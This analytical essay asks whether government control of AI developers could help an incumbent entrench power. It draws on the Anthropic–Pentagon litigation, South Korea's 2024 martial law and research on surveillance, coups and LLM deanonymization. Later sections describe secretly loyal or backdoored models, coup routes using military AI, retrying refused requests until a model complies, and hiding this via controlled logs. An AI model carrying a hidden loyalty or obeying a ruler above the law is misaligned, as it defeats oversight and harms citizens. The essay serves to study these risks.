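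This timeline is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei refused the contract term in a public statement, and the punishment a day later could have been for the refusal or for the statement. The complaints about the press in Michael's memo are stronger evidence for Lin's reading of the government's motives. But she and the majority applied different statutes to the label itself, and a broad definition of risk can cover an honest supplier even if officials also resented what it said.

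Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate deception. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

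On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when the law's history in Congress points to narrower threats. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

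For now, both rulings stand, so the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but other agencies may buy Claude and contractors may use it in their other work. Even Lin accepted that the department can choose another supplier, so Anthropic's refusal could prevent the two uses only if other developers also refused.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI says the deal rules out mass surveillance within the United States, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a social credit system. These include both uses Anthropic had refused.

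The contract language OpenAI published was less strict. It let the department use the models for all lawful purposes, and barred them from directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy already required human control. OpenAI said the contract referred to those rules as they stood at the time, so later changes to them would not loosen it. After critics called the surveillance terms too weak, OpenAI and the department added a clause against intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

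OpenAI also kept some practical control. It supplied the models only through the cloud, ran its own safety filters and assigned engineers with security clearances to the work. Amodei, whose company had just lost the business, dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. Outsiders can't easily tell how well the filters work, but OpenAI's engineers might see it if the department broke the agreement.

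The agreement partly supports the objection that governments can simply buy AI. The department lost one frontier supplier and found another the same day, on terms that gave it much of what it wanted. OpenAI could still object to a particular use, go public or withdraw, but it had seen how Anthropic was treated and knew the same could happen to it.

### What control would add

Control could give a government six things that an ordinary AI contract does not. It could get some of them by other means.

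| Addition | By contract | By law, without a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining to end refusals | Yes, if a developer agrees | Uncertain |
| Models not yet released | Mostly | Yes, if Congress requires early access |
| Power to deny rivals access | Only if the developer agrees | For foreigners, yes; for domestic opponents, probably not |
| Users' conversations | Not in bulk without betraying users | For particular people, usually with a court's approval |
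| Direction of compute | Yes, at a price | Partly, through priority orders |
| The default assistant | Very little | Very little |

**Retraining.** Developers already adjust models for government customers. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A government can also download an open-weight model and retrain it without anyone's permission. That model would be weaker than the best ones, but it may be good enough to sort through millions of messages. Control adds the ability to retrain the strongest model and set the rules for every later version. Katsas distrusted Anthropic because whoever trains the next Claude shapes what it will do, and a government that took over the company would gain that power. Some trained refusals might survive a seizure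 for a time, but the people who could remove them would work for the government.

Officials can get a good deal of access to unreleased models through cooperation, as they did with voluntary testing and with Anthropic's promises after the Fable 5 ban. Congress could make this access compulsory, but while it is voluntary, the developer decides what to show and when. A government that controlled the developer would know about every model in training and could keep one for itself.

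**Denying rivals access.** The government used the export-control letter of June 2026 to cut foreigners off from Fable 5 without owning Anthropic. A president who tried to bar only a newspaper or an opposition party would probably lose in court, for the reasons Lin gave in Anthropic's case. A developer under state control could act more quietly, by suspending their accounts for a supposed breach of its terms or by giving them a worse model.

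Congress and the courts could come to depend on the same AI supplier as the executive. In August 2025 Anthropic announced an agreement with the federal government's purchasing agency to deliver Claude to all three branches. If the executive controlled Anthropic, judges and legislators would draft documents and ask questions on a system run by the branch they are meant to restrain.

**Users' conversations.** Investigators can already use a warrant to get a suspect's messages from a company, but they have to name the suspect and persuade a judge, and the company can contest the demand. Officials who ran the company could search all users' conversations at once. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, would still apply, but no independent company would be there to object, and users would struggle to prove that anyone had read their messages. Officials could also order the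 developer to keep conversations longer than it does now.

**Direction of compute.** A government can already rent chips, build data centres or use the Defense Production Act to have its orders filled first. Seizing a developer would give it chips that are already running and that customers are paying for. To buy the same amount of compute, a president would have to ask Congress for money, and legislators could ask what it was for. The gain might be small, though, because cloud companies own much of the compute that developers use.

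A government can advertise or launch a chatbot, but it cannot easily buy an audience of hundreds of millions of people who already turn to one assistant by habit. Ordering a private developer to make its assistant favour the president would raise serious First Amendment problems. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), which Lin cited, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that pressure on a group's business relationships had nothing to do with speech.

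Ownership might weaken that protection. American courts generally let the government choose its own message when it speaks, and the government could claim that a state-owned assistant's answers are its own speech. No court has ruled on that argument. Even if it failed, a challenger would still have to notice that the answers had changed and show who had changed them.

### Claude Mythos Preview and exclusive access

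Exclusive access can make a capability far more dangerous. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to help them secure their software. The company did not release the model to the public because it was so good at hacking.

The US government got access to Mythos without seizing anything. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic briefed senior officials before any outsider could use the model and later gave government partners access. According to news reports, the National Security Agency was deploying it around mid-April, about six weeks after Hegseth declared Anthropic a threat to national security. A government that can get the best hacking model in the world from a company it is fighting in court may seem to have little to gain from owning that company.

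But the government did not have Mythos to itself. An attacker can exploit a flaw only until someone fixes it, and the Glasswing partners had the same model to help them find and fix flaws. If a government had been the only user, it could have kept every flaw it found secret and used them against a foreign army, or against opposition organisers' phones, a judge's email or a newspaper's records of its sources. American intelligence agencies already have skilled hackers, but sole access would let them attack more targets with fewer people needing to know.

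A government could try to buy exclusive use of a model, but the developer would have to give up all its other customers for that model, and its staff would know what the government had. Congress could instead restrict the most capable models by law, as it did with nuclear weapons designs. Officials would then decide who may use a model and for what, which is most of what state control involves, even if the government does not own the developer.

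Exclusive access may not last long. About two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. A government in control of Anthropic could have blocked that release, but it could not have stopped rival developers from catching up.

### Which additions matter for entrenchment

Compute and early access add the least to an incumbent's hold on power, because a government can already get both with money or an ordinary statute, and neither weakens a court or sways an election unless someone uses it that way. Retraining the model matters more, though how much depends on the task. A government could use a willing supplier or an open-weight model for much of its message sorting and propaganda writing, but it would need the strongest model for the most advanced hacking.

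The larger gains are users' conversations with the developer's assistant and their trust in it, which a government cannot download and would struggle to buy. Both could help an incumbent stay in power. Officials could use the conversations to find opponents before they organise, and they could use the trusted assistant to shape what voters learn about a scandal. Exclusive access to a model like Mythos would be a similarly large gain while it lasted, because it could let officials read what judges, reporters and legislators say in private.

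However, many users might switch to a rival if they saw soldiers or officials enter a developer's headquarters. The government would still have their old conversations but would reach fewer people. It would benefit for longer if it took control quietly, through special shares or steady pressure on the company's managers.

A purchase also leaves someone outside the government who can refuse. The public learned what the department was asking for because Anthropic refused and then sued. Managers appointed by the president would have accepted the terms, and no lawsuit would have revealed Michael's memo. That protection is weaker when the government can punish a refusal. Anthropic warns in its petition that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for turning down Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the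 ruling stands, it will be easier for a government to buy some of what it would otherwise have to seize.

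## Could AI replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a ruler needs?

Every ruler needs people to guard buildings, make arrests, collect taxes and count votes, any of whom can refuse, work slowly or talk to a reporter. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the government found another supplier the same day, but a president has fewer alternatives when soldiers refuse an order. If AI could do the jobs of soldiers and officials, an incumbent who controlled the AI would need fewer of them.

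Selectorate theory, which Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), assumes that leaders want above all to stay in power. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader. Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* gives the examples of citizens in a democracy, shareholders in a company and the royal family in Saudi Arabia. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. According to *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (Hanson and Gallagher, 2012), the theory uses the sizes of these two groups to explain, in broad terms, which policies rulers pursue.

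Suppose a ruler has $1 billion a year to spend on staying in power. If the ruler needs 1,000 supporters, each can get $1 million, which buys a lot of loyalty. With 10 million supporters, each would get only $100, and the ruler would do better to spend the money on roads and schools that all of them use. According to selectorate theory, as described in the Alignment Forum explainer *Selectorate Theory*, this is why governments that need many supporters provide more public goods. A ruler who could replace 900 of the 1,000 supporters with machines could pay the other 100 the same amount and have up to $900 million left for the machines and anything else. The theory also predicts that supporters are more loyal when the ruler can easily replace them, so AI could weaken officials' bargaining power before it takes any of their jobs.

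Selectorate theory doesn't fit this question perfectly. In the United States, the winning coalition is the voters who deliver a majority in the Electoral College, and an incumbent can't replace them with software while elections still decide who governs. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, by Gallagher and Hanson, questions how useful the theory's concepts are even in authoritarian systems, where formal rules for changing leaders may be missing or irrelevant. Leaders also need soldiers to follow orders, even though those soldiers may have no influence over who leads the country.

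*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight. Governments that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to fund schools and extend political rights. Soldiers and police also limit what a government can do. If it treats them or their communities too badly, they can overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Individual officers can also refuse particular orders. AI could weaken all of these limits without anyone planning a coup, because governments have ordinary reasons to automate, such as saving money and keeping up with rival states.

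Kulveit and colleagues support this by pointing to states that depend less on taxpayers because they have oil revenue. The finding that oil discoveries help autocrats stay in power fits their argument. But Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, so a government that needs its taxpayers less will not necessarily escape other checks on its power.

### Martial law in Seoul

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, attempted a self-coup that depended on soldiers and officials obeying him. The opposition controlled the National Assembly and had been blocking his budget and impeaching his officials. Yoon declared martial law, and his military commander banned all political activity. But the constitution let the Assembly end martial law by majority vote, so Yoon needed to keep lawmakers out of the chamber or remove them before they could vote.

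According to Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), a translation of the Constitutional Court's later ruling, Yoon phoned the national police chief six times, and officers closed off the Assembly. Some lawmakers climbed the walls to get in, and others never made it inside.

The special forces took longer to arrive. Their helicopters needed clearance to cross Seoul's airspace, and Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused it three times because the troops would not clearly explain why they were coming. According to *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025), his refusals delayed them by 40 minutes, which gave more lawmakers time to reach the building.

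Soldiers eventually broke windows to get inside. General Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the special forces, later testified that Yoon had told him by phone to "drag out the people inside" (The Korea Times, 2025). The defence minister said the order was to bring out *yowon* (commandos), not *euiwon* (lawmakers). The Constitutional Court found that Yoon had given the order to remove the people inside. Another officer testified that he overheard Yoon tell a second general to break down the door with gunfire if necessary, according to Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*.

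Kwak said he had kept live ammunition from individual soldiers and told them not to enter the chamber. At 01:02, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon's cabinet lifted it at about 04:30.

Won describes several other people who resisted that night. When a general ordered troops to seize the election commission's servers, his legal director and all six of her colleagues objected that it would be illegal. A legal officer in the army's 1st Corps gave similar advice, and the corps sent no troops. The deputy head of the intelligence service, Hong Jang-won, did not carry out an order to help arrest Yoon's opponents. Some soldiers sent to an election commission building slowed down or pulled off at rest stops on the way, and after arriving, some passed the time eating noodles at a nearby convenience store.

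Many others obeyed. About 1,600 troops deployed. Some of them entered the election commission's headquarters, confiscated staff phones and recorded its computer systems. The police chief did not help with the arrests, but he sent officers to block the Assembly. The Constitutional Court removed him because he had "actively disrupted" the Assembly's work, according to Newsday (2025). Just Security reports that a criminal court sentenced him to 12 years in prison and the defence minister to 30.

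It is unclear whether some officers resisted at all. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun told reinforcements not to cross a bridge on the way to the Assembly. According to Asia News Network's *Court adds extra hearing to impeached South Korean President Yoon's trial*, he testified that no soldier could have considered the order to remove lawmakers normal and that he had needed time to think. Won counts him among the heroes of the night, and one special prosecutor declined to charge him.

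In August 2026 a second special prosecutor charged Cho Seong-hyeon over deploying troops and failing to withdraw them promptly, according to Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. Investigators had evidence that he told the waiting soldiers to leave their guns behind and take their batons, according to Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops*. Officers who might go to prison have a strong motive to say they were stalling. But whatever Cho's motives, the Assembly voted before any troops got into the chamber. The Constitutional Court attributed this to public resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their duties passively.

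The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December. Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* that he then used presidential security forces to resist arrest, so at least some of the people around him were still willing to help. The Constitutional Court removed him the following April. In February 2026, a court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection, and he has appealed.

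On 4 December 2026 an appeals court sentenced former South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol to 23 years in another case, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). The case concerned drones he had sent to Pyongyang in October 2024 to create a pretext for martial law. The military carried out the operation. To soldiers, a secret flight over North Korea could pass for ordinary military work much more easily than an order to drag lawmakers out of parliament.

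### Fifty people or five

An illegal order is more likely to succeed when fewer people have to comply. Suppose an order needs 50 people, each has a 5% chance of refusing independently of the others, and a single refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that all 50 comply is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If AI that always obeys takes over 45 of the jobs, only five people have to comply, and the chance of success rises to about 77%.

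| People who must comply | Each refuses 1% of the time | Each refuses 5% of the time | Each refuses 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 8% | Under 0.01% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 1% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 33% |

These percentages are the order's chance of success. A ruler who needs only five people can also choose the five most loyal. If that cuts each one's chance of refusing to 1%, the chance of success rises from 8% to 95%.

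But people in the same army share training and hear the same news, so their decisions are not independent. Suppose that nine times out of ten nobody sees anything wrong with an order, and that otherwise each person has a 50% chance of refusing. Each person still refuses 5% of the time on average. But the order now succeeds about 90% of the time whether it needs 50 people or five, so replacing most of them with AI gains the ruler almost nothing. The ruler would gain more by making the order look normal. One open refusal can also encourage others, which makes a large group harder to control.

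A single refusal may not be enough either. Colonel Kim refused the helicopters three times, and they still reached the Assembly. If a plan involving 50 people can survive up to five refusals rather than none, its chance of success rises from 8% to 96%, again assuming that each person decides independently. Refusals were effective in Seoul partly because Yoon was in a hurry. A 40-minute delay would do much less to stop a plan that an incumbent could spend two years carrying out.

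The calculation shows that AI helps a ruler most when an order is obviously wrong and has to pass through many people, each of whom is hard to bypass. It cannot predict whether a coup would succeed, because nobody knows the true refusal rate for an order like Yoon's.

### Three ways to need fewer people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. The paper considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as hacking, designing weapons and planning strategy, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers.

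Singular loyalty means that an AI system obeys one person or small group ahead of the law or the institution it serves. It could come about without a plot. In one scenario, a military under pressure from a rival buys robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first if they conflict. In some situations, the robots then follow illegal orders. A head of state could reasonably argue for robots that obey the head of state, because in many countries that person is the commander-in-chief.

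The second risk is secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its institution while working for somebody else. Forethought worries most about a developer's chief executive, who could order the AI systems doing the company's research to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could pass it on to their successors and eventually to military systems built with their help. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until a certain trigger appears, but in its April 2025 report Forethought considered these deceptions basic and easy to discover. If the state seized the developer, the president might choose its chief executive, so this risk and the risk of an overreaching president could become the same one.

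The third is exclusive access, which would give a few people much better advice, hacking tools and weapons designs than everyone else. It would also make the other two easier. A president could ask an AI adviser which military systems would support a coup, and auditors with weaker models might miss a hidden loyalty.

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. A leader could give orders to systems that were built to obey the leader, or call on systems with a secret loyalty. A group with the best hacking tools could disable some of the military's autonomous weapons and take over others, which would be easier if the weapons shared the same software flaws. A group could also secretly build its own force, using AI to design the weapons and robots to make them. A head of state might do this by misusing military procurement to equip a personal guard. The first three routes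 require militaries to have already deployed autonomous weapons widely, and the fourth requires factories that can run without many people.

An incumbent could also remove checks on their power more slowly, without military AI. Governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could use these powers against selected opponents. The president could also use AI to replace officials who might leak or refuse, even in electoral commissions. AI could also give the president expert advice on winning elections and exploiting gaps in the constitution.

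The report supports these routes with plausible scenarios but has no direct evidence, since nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind. Its argument also depends heavily on AI becoming far more capable than it was in early 2025. For an incumbent who has seized a developer, singular loyalty in the civil service looks like the easiest place to start. It needs no robots or secrecy, and the president could defend it as making the bureaucracy answer to an elected leader.

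### The honest tax auditor

In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, imagines AI replacing the staff of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. The agency's leaders could then investigate their political enemies on a large scale. Barak thinks current models are at or near the level needed to automate much of the agency's work.

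The AI auditors in this example could all be honest. Suppose that officials choose 5,000 opposition donors and give each one's tax return to a separate copy of a model. Each copy follows the law and reports only real mistakes. Many complicated returns contain mistakes, so many of the donors owe penalties. The abuse is that officials chose these people because they were opposition donors, which no copy can detect from a single return. Barak points out that human auditors go home and read the news, so they may work out what is going on.

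A human auditor with a few files might miss the pattern too. But human auditors talk to each other, and one might notice that all the files in the office belong to the same party's donors. An agency could give its AI auditors similar knowledge by letting them remember past cases, read the news and compare their lists. Barak notes that AI can increase oversight as well as surveillance, and a model that examined all 5,000 cases together could probably find the bias faster than any person. But the agency's leaders would decide whether to run that check, unless a court or legislature could get the records.

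In this example, the leaders do not need 5,000 auditors to accept an illegal order, because each audit is legal on its own. They only need a few people to draw up the list and keep quiet about it.

### What governments had automated by late 2026

By late 2026, governments had delegated far more thinking than physical force to AI. US defence staff used frontier models for intelligence and cyber work, and in March Barak mentioned reports that AI was helping people choose targets in Iran. Civilian agencies also used AI, but agencies' lists of AI projects do not show how often an official still makes the final decision, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how much discretion officials have given up.

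No country is publicly known to have a robot army that could take over its capital. The jobs Yoon needed done in Seoul are a better guide to how much human cooperation AI could replace. The last column of this table is a rough judgement about the technology in late 2026, assuming the government had already connected it to the necessary systems.

| Job | What people did in 2024 | Could AI do it? |
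|---|---|---|
| Clear helicopters to cross the city | Refused three times, then allowed it | Yes |
| Advise whether seizing servers is legal | Objected | Yes, though commanders might distrust its advice |
| Locate politicians for arrest | Did not cooperate | Mostly, with access to phone data |
| Copy the election commission's data | Entered and recorded the systems | Possibly, by hacking |
| Block the Assembly's gates | Mostly complied | No |
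| Remove lawmakers from the chamber | Held back | No |

AI could have replaced several of the people who slowed Yoon down, but he would still have needed soldiers and police at the Assembly. The obvious objection to an AI-enabled coup is therefore that robots lag behind software. Forethought accepts that robots must improve significantly before they can match people at all physical tasks. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1.

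Barak replies that an abusive government would not need better robots, because it already has a monopoly on violence. His argument holds for tax collection, since most people pay a penalty without a soldier at the door. It is less convincing for Seoul, where the soldiers themselves hesitated. Forethought argues instead that a ruler would not have to automate the whole military. Some past coups succeeded with just a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. A few reliable robot units might likewise be enough if human soldiers elsewhere did not intervene.

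AI could also reduce the number of human soldiers able to refuse. Many of the soldiers in Seoul did not know where they were going until they were on their way. An AI planner could divide an operation into small tasks that each looked routine and hold back the order that revealed the operation's purpose until the last few minutes. The plotters would still have to give that order to somebody, so some people could still refuse.

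Rules on autonomous weapons offer only limited protection. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires such weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requires senior officials to review many of them. It does not require a person to approve every strike, and the department can change it because it is a department policy. Barak welcomes the limits on autonomous weapons in OpenAI's contract but doubts that anyone would have used a large cloud model to fly a killer drone, because one main reason to use autonomous drones is that they keep working when an enemy jams their connection.

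These rules mainly address the danger that a machine will kill someone by mistake. They do much less to stop a machine from killing or arresting its intended target on an illegal order. A president who personally decides when a weapon fires has exercised human judgement. To protect against a self-coup, a rule would also have to specify how many people must agree and ensure that some of them do not owe their jobs to the president.

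### Could the AI refuse?

An AI system might refuse an illegal order too, and Forethought does not expect AI systems to be blindly loyal to leaders by default. A model that reliably followed the law could be a stronger check than a human official, because it would have no family to threaten, no pension to lose and no use for a bribe. If every government office used the same model, it might refuse an illegal order in all of them.

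The same uniformity could help a ruler. If 50 officials each have a 5% chance of refusing, there is a good chance that at least one will. But if 50 copies of a model all make the same decision, with a 5% chance of refusing, the order goes through 95% of the time. In Seoul, the officers who resisted worked for different commands and had different reasons.

A ruler can also repeat a request that a model has refused. If a model refuses an illegal request 95% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it complies at least once in 50 attempts is about 92%. This matters most for tasks that a ruler needs done only once, such as writing a program to break into a judge's email. Real models may refuse more consistently. Somebody may also notice the repeated requests in the logs, but an incumbent who controls the developer may control the logs too.

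Even a model trying to obey the law may not know what the law requires. South Korean presidents can lawfully declare martial law, and Yoon said he was defending the country from "anti-state forces". In the first hour after the declaration, a model would have had to judge whether there was a real emergency, whether the cabinet had properly discussed the declaration and whether soldiers could enter the Assembly. A model that refused whenever the law was unclear would be of little use in a real crisis, but one that trusted the president in those cases would be very useful in a self-coup.

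The government may also push developers to make more obedient models. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling treats Claude's trained refusals as a legitimate reason to exclude Anthropic from defence work, which gives its competitors a commercial reason to sell models that refuse less. A government that had seized a developer could go further and retrain the model, changing how every copy responded to the next order. Yoon could dismiss an official who disobeyed him, as he did with Hong, but he still had to find another person willing to do the job.

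## Could AI surveillance stop opposition from organising?

The crowds that resisted Yoon's martial law gathered within hours, but most opposition takes longer to build. People who want to strike, march or campaign against a government have to find others who agree, settle on a time and place, and trust that enough people will turn up. A government that can watch them do this can step in while the group is still small.

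An example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows how much timing can matter. Suppose 100 people in a town dislike the government. The first will protest alone, the second will protest if one other person does, the third if two others do, and so on up to the last, who will only join a crowd of 99. If nobody interferes, all 100 end up protesting. If police detain the second person the night before, the protest stops at one because the others are waiting for a bigger crowd, though the 98 people at home still dislike the government. Real towns have several people willing to go second, so one arrest would rarely be enough. But if the police knew whom to detain, they would need to detain far fewer people by acting early than by waiting.

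Knowing who the determined opponents are can also change how a ruler treats everybody else. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2021) starts from the problem that dictators do not know what individual citizens think of them. Such a ruler may try to keep the whole population content. A ruler who can identify the most radical opponents can instead repress them and spend less on keeping everyone else content.

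### The Stasi's payroll

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, opened letters, broke into apartments and disrupted opposition groups. According to the BStU, the German agency that kept its files, the Stasi had more than 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators by 1988. East Germany had about 16 million people, or roughly 180 for every full-time employee. At the same ratio, the United States would need nearly four million unofficial collaborators and about 1.9 million full-time staff, which is more than its active-duty armed forces.

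The Stasi still could not save the government. Its files were of little use once the protests grew too large to stop without mass shootings, which the leadership did not order. Activists occupied a Stasi building in Erfurt on 4 December 1989, and a crowd stormed the Berlin headquarters on 15 January 1990.

AI could do much of the reading and listening that surveillance requires. However, Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes research by Han Zhang, who argues that information prevents protest only if local police and neighbourhood workers act on it. Governments used to have little idea whether these people were patrolling and reporting, but Zhang says digital technology now lets a government watch them as well. This would make it easier to catch an officer who delays carrying out an illegal job.

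### A hundredth of a cent per frame

In March 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated the cost of having AI watch every security camera in the United States. The estimate, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, assumes 100 million cameras and a model that processes one frame from each every ten seconds. Each frame uses 1,000 tokens, the small units of text or image data that models process, and a good enough open-weight model costs 10 cents per million tokens.

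At that price a frame costs a hundredth of a cent. One camera produces about 3.15 million frames a year at this rate, so watching it costs about $315 a year, and watching all 100 million costs about $31.5 billion. Patel's "about 30 billion dollars" is right, given those inputs.

Patel also assumes that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold each year. If the price has fallen at that rate since March, it would be about 1.8 cents per million tokens in December 2026. The number of cameras is uncertain too. A court brief by OpenAI and Google employees, quoted in the forum post *I want the deal that the US government got*, gave a figure of about 70 million for 2018.

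| Price per million tokens | Cost per camera per year | 70 million cameras | 100 million cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents (Patel's figure, March 2026) | $315 | $22 billion | $31.5 billion |
| 1.8 cents (Patel's trend, December 2026) | $56 | $3.9 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 1 cent (Patel's trend, March 2027) | $32 | $2.2 billion | $3.2 billion |

The lower two rows are projections, and prices may not follow the trend. All three rows leave out the cost of moving and storing the video, and the harder problem of getting it. Shops, offices and homeowners own many of the cameras and have not connected them to any government network.

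A government trying to stop an opposition movement would not need to watch every camera, though. Watching the 10,000 nearest to party offices, union halls and main squares would cost about $3 million a year even at the March price. Text is cheaper still. If each of about 260 million American adults writes 3,000 tokens of messages a day (roughly 2,000 words), a model could read all of them for about $28 million a year. The cost of analysis is therefore no longer much of an obstacle for a rich country, and the remaining protection comes from limits on what data the government can get and what it may do with the results.

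### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on whether AI surveillance reduces protest comes from China and concerns facial recognition, an older technology than today's chatbots. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) gathered news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They then searched almost three million procurement contracts for government purchases of facial-recognition AI and matched these to the events by place and date.

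Police and other security agencies bought more of this AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an area roughly the size of a large county or city region) rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much something varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Some other local change might have caused both increases, so Beraja and colleagues also looked at unrest that weather had helped cause. A thunderstorm can affect whether people protest, but it gives police no separate reason to buy facial recognition. Purchases also rose after weather-driven unrest.

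It was harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy AI where they expect trouble. A simple comparison might make it look as if facial recognition caused protests, so the researchers compared how prefectures responded to weather that usually goes with unrest. Where security agencies had one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI, that weather led to about a quarter less unrest than it otherwise would have. The reduction rose to about half where the agencies had also bought many high-resolution cameras, while cameras without the AI made no measurable difference. AI bought by hospitals, banks and schools made no clear difference either, which counts against the idea that some prefectures had less unrest simply because they were better governed. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

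The estimate for AI alone is imprecise. In its simplest version, the plausible range runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. The prefectures also did not get AI at random, and those that bought a lot may have tightened control in other ways at the same time. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

A later study, the August 2026 conference paper *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, found a similar pattern with much more data on protests and cameras. It used 8.2 million street-view images to map cameras in China and compared the map with 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. The number of cameras alone had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. In the most heavily watched spots, cameras reduced protests within about 200 metres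 and may have pushed some of them a few streets away. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* explains these results by arguing that cameras mainly affect where people protest, while facial recognition lets the authorities identify organisers and go after them before a protest grows. The city-level result is a correlation, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the weather comparison.

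*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) reports that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after unrest at home, and that these imports coincide with a wider decline in their institutions. Rulers may be using the technology to weaken checks on their power, or they may have already been weakening those checks when they bought it.

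### Who wrote the anonymous post?

Facial recognition identifies people once they are out in public. Much organising starts earlier, when people write under false names to find allies without exposing themselves. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current language models can identify such writers.

Researchers removed the identifying links and other direct identifiers from the accounts of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their real identities. An AI agent with web access correctly named 226 of them, or 67%. When it gave a name, it was right about 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so a government could investigate 100,000 anonymous critics for $100,000 to $400,000.

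A second test tried to match people's LinkedIn profiles to their accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When set to guess only if it was confident enough to be right 99% of the time, the system found the accounts of 45% of these people. An older method that did not use language models found 0.1%. The agent also identified at least 9 of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some personal details, although the researchers had to judge those matches by hand.

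People who reveal less are harder to identify. When the researchers tried to link two sets of film discussions by the same Reddit users, at 90% precision they matched 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. The main tests probably overstate how many careful dissidents a government would find, because they used people who had put a LinkedIn address on their forum profile and so were not trying hard to hide. In most of the tests, every person the system searched for was in the data. A police force would search for many people who were not, so more of its guesses would be wrong.

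Even so, a moderate success rate could badly damage a movement. If a forum has 200 anonymous organisers and the police can identify 60, the other 140 do not know whether they have been identified too. Some will stop posting, and newcomers will have a harder time finding anyone to join.

### False alarms and clever citizens

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, *Journal of Democracy*, 2026) argues that better AI cannot give rulers the control they hope for, mainly because serious opponents are rare. If a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and classifies each person with 99% accuracy, it will probably catch all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one in a thousand of its suspects would be a real threat. Following every lead would waste police time and anger many people, but ignoring most of the leads could mean missing the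 ten.

The calculation is correct, but it applies best to a government trying to predict who might become an opponent. Detecting a march that 30 people are already arranging in a group chat requires much less guesswork. A government can also reduce false alarms by running a slower, more careful check on the people its first system flags, as long as the second check does not repeat the first one's mistakes. And an incumbent may not mind false alarms much if each suspect faces a tax audit or a lost permit, which attracts less attention than an arrest.

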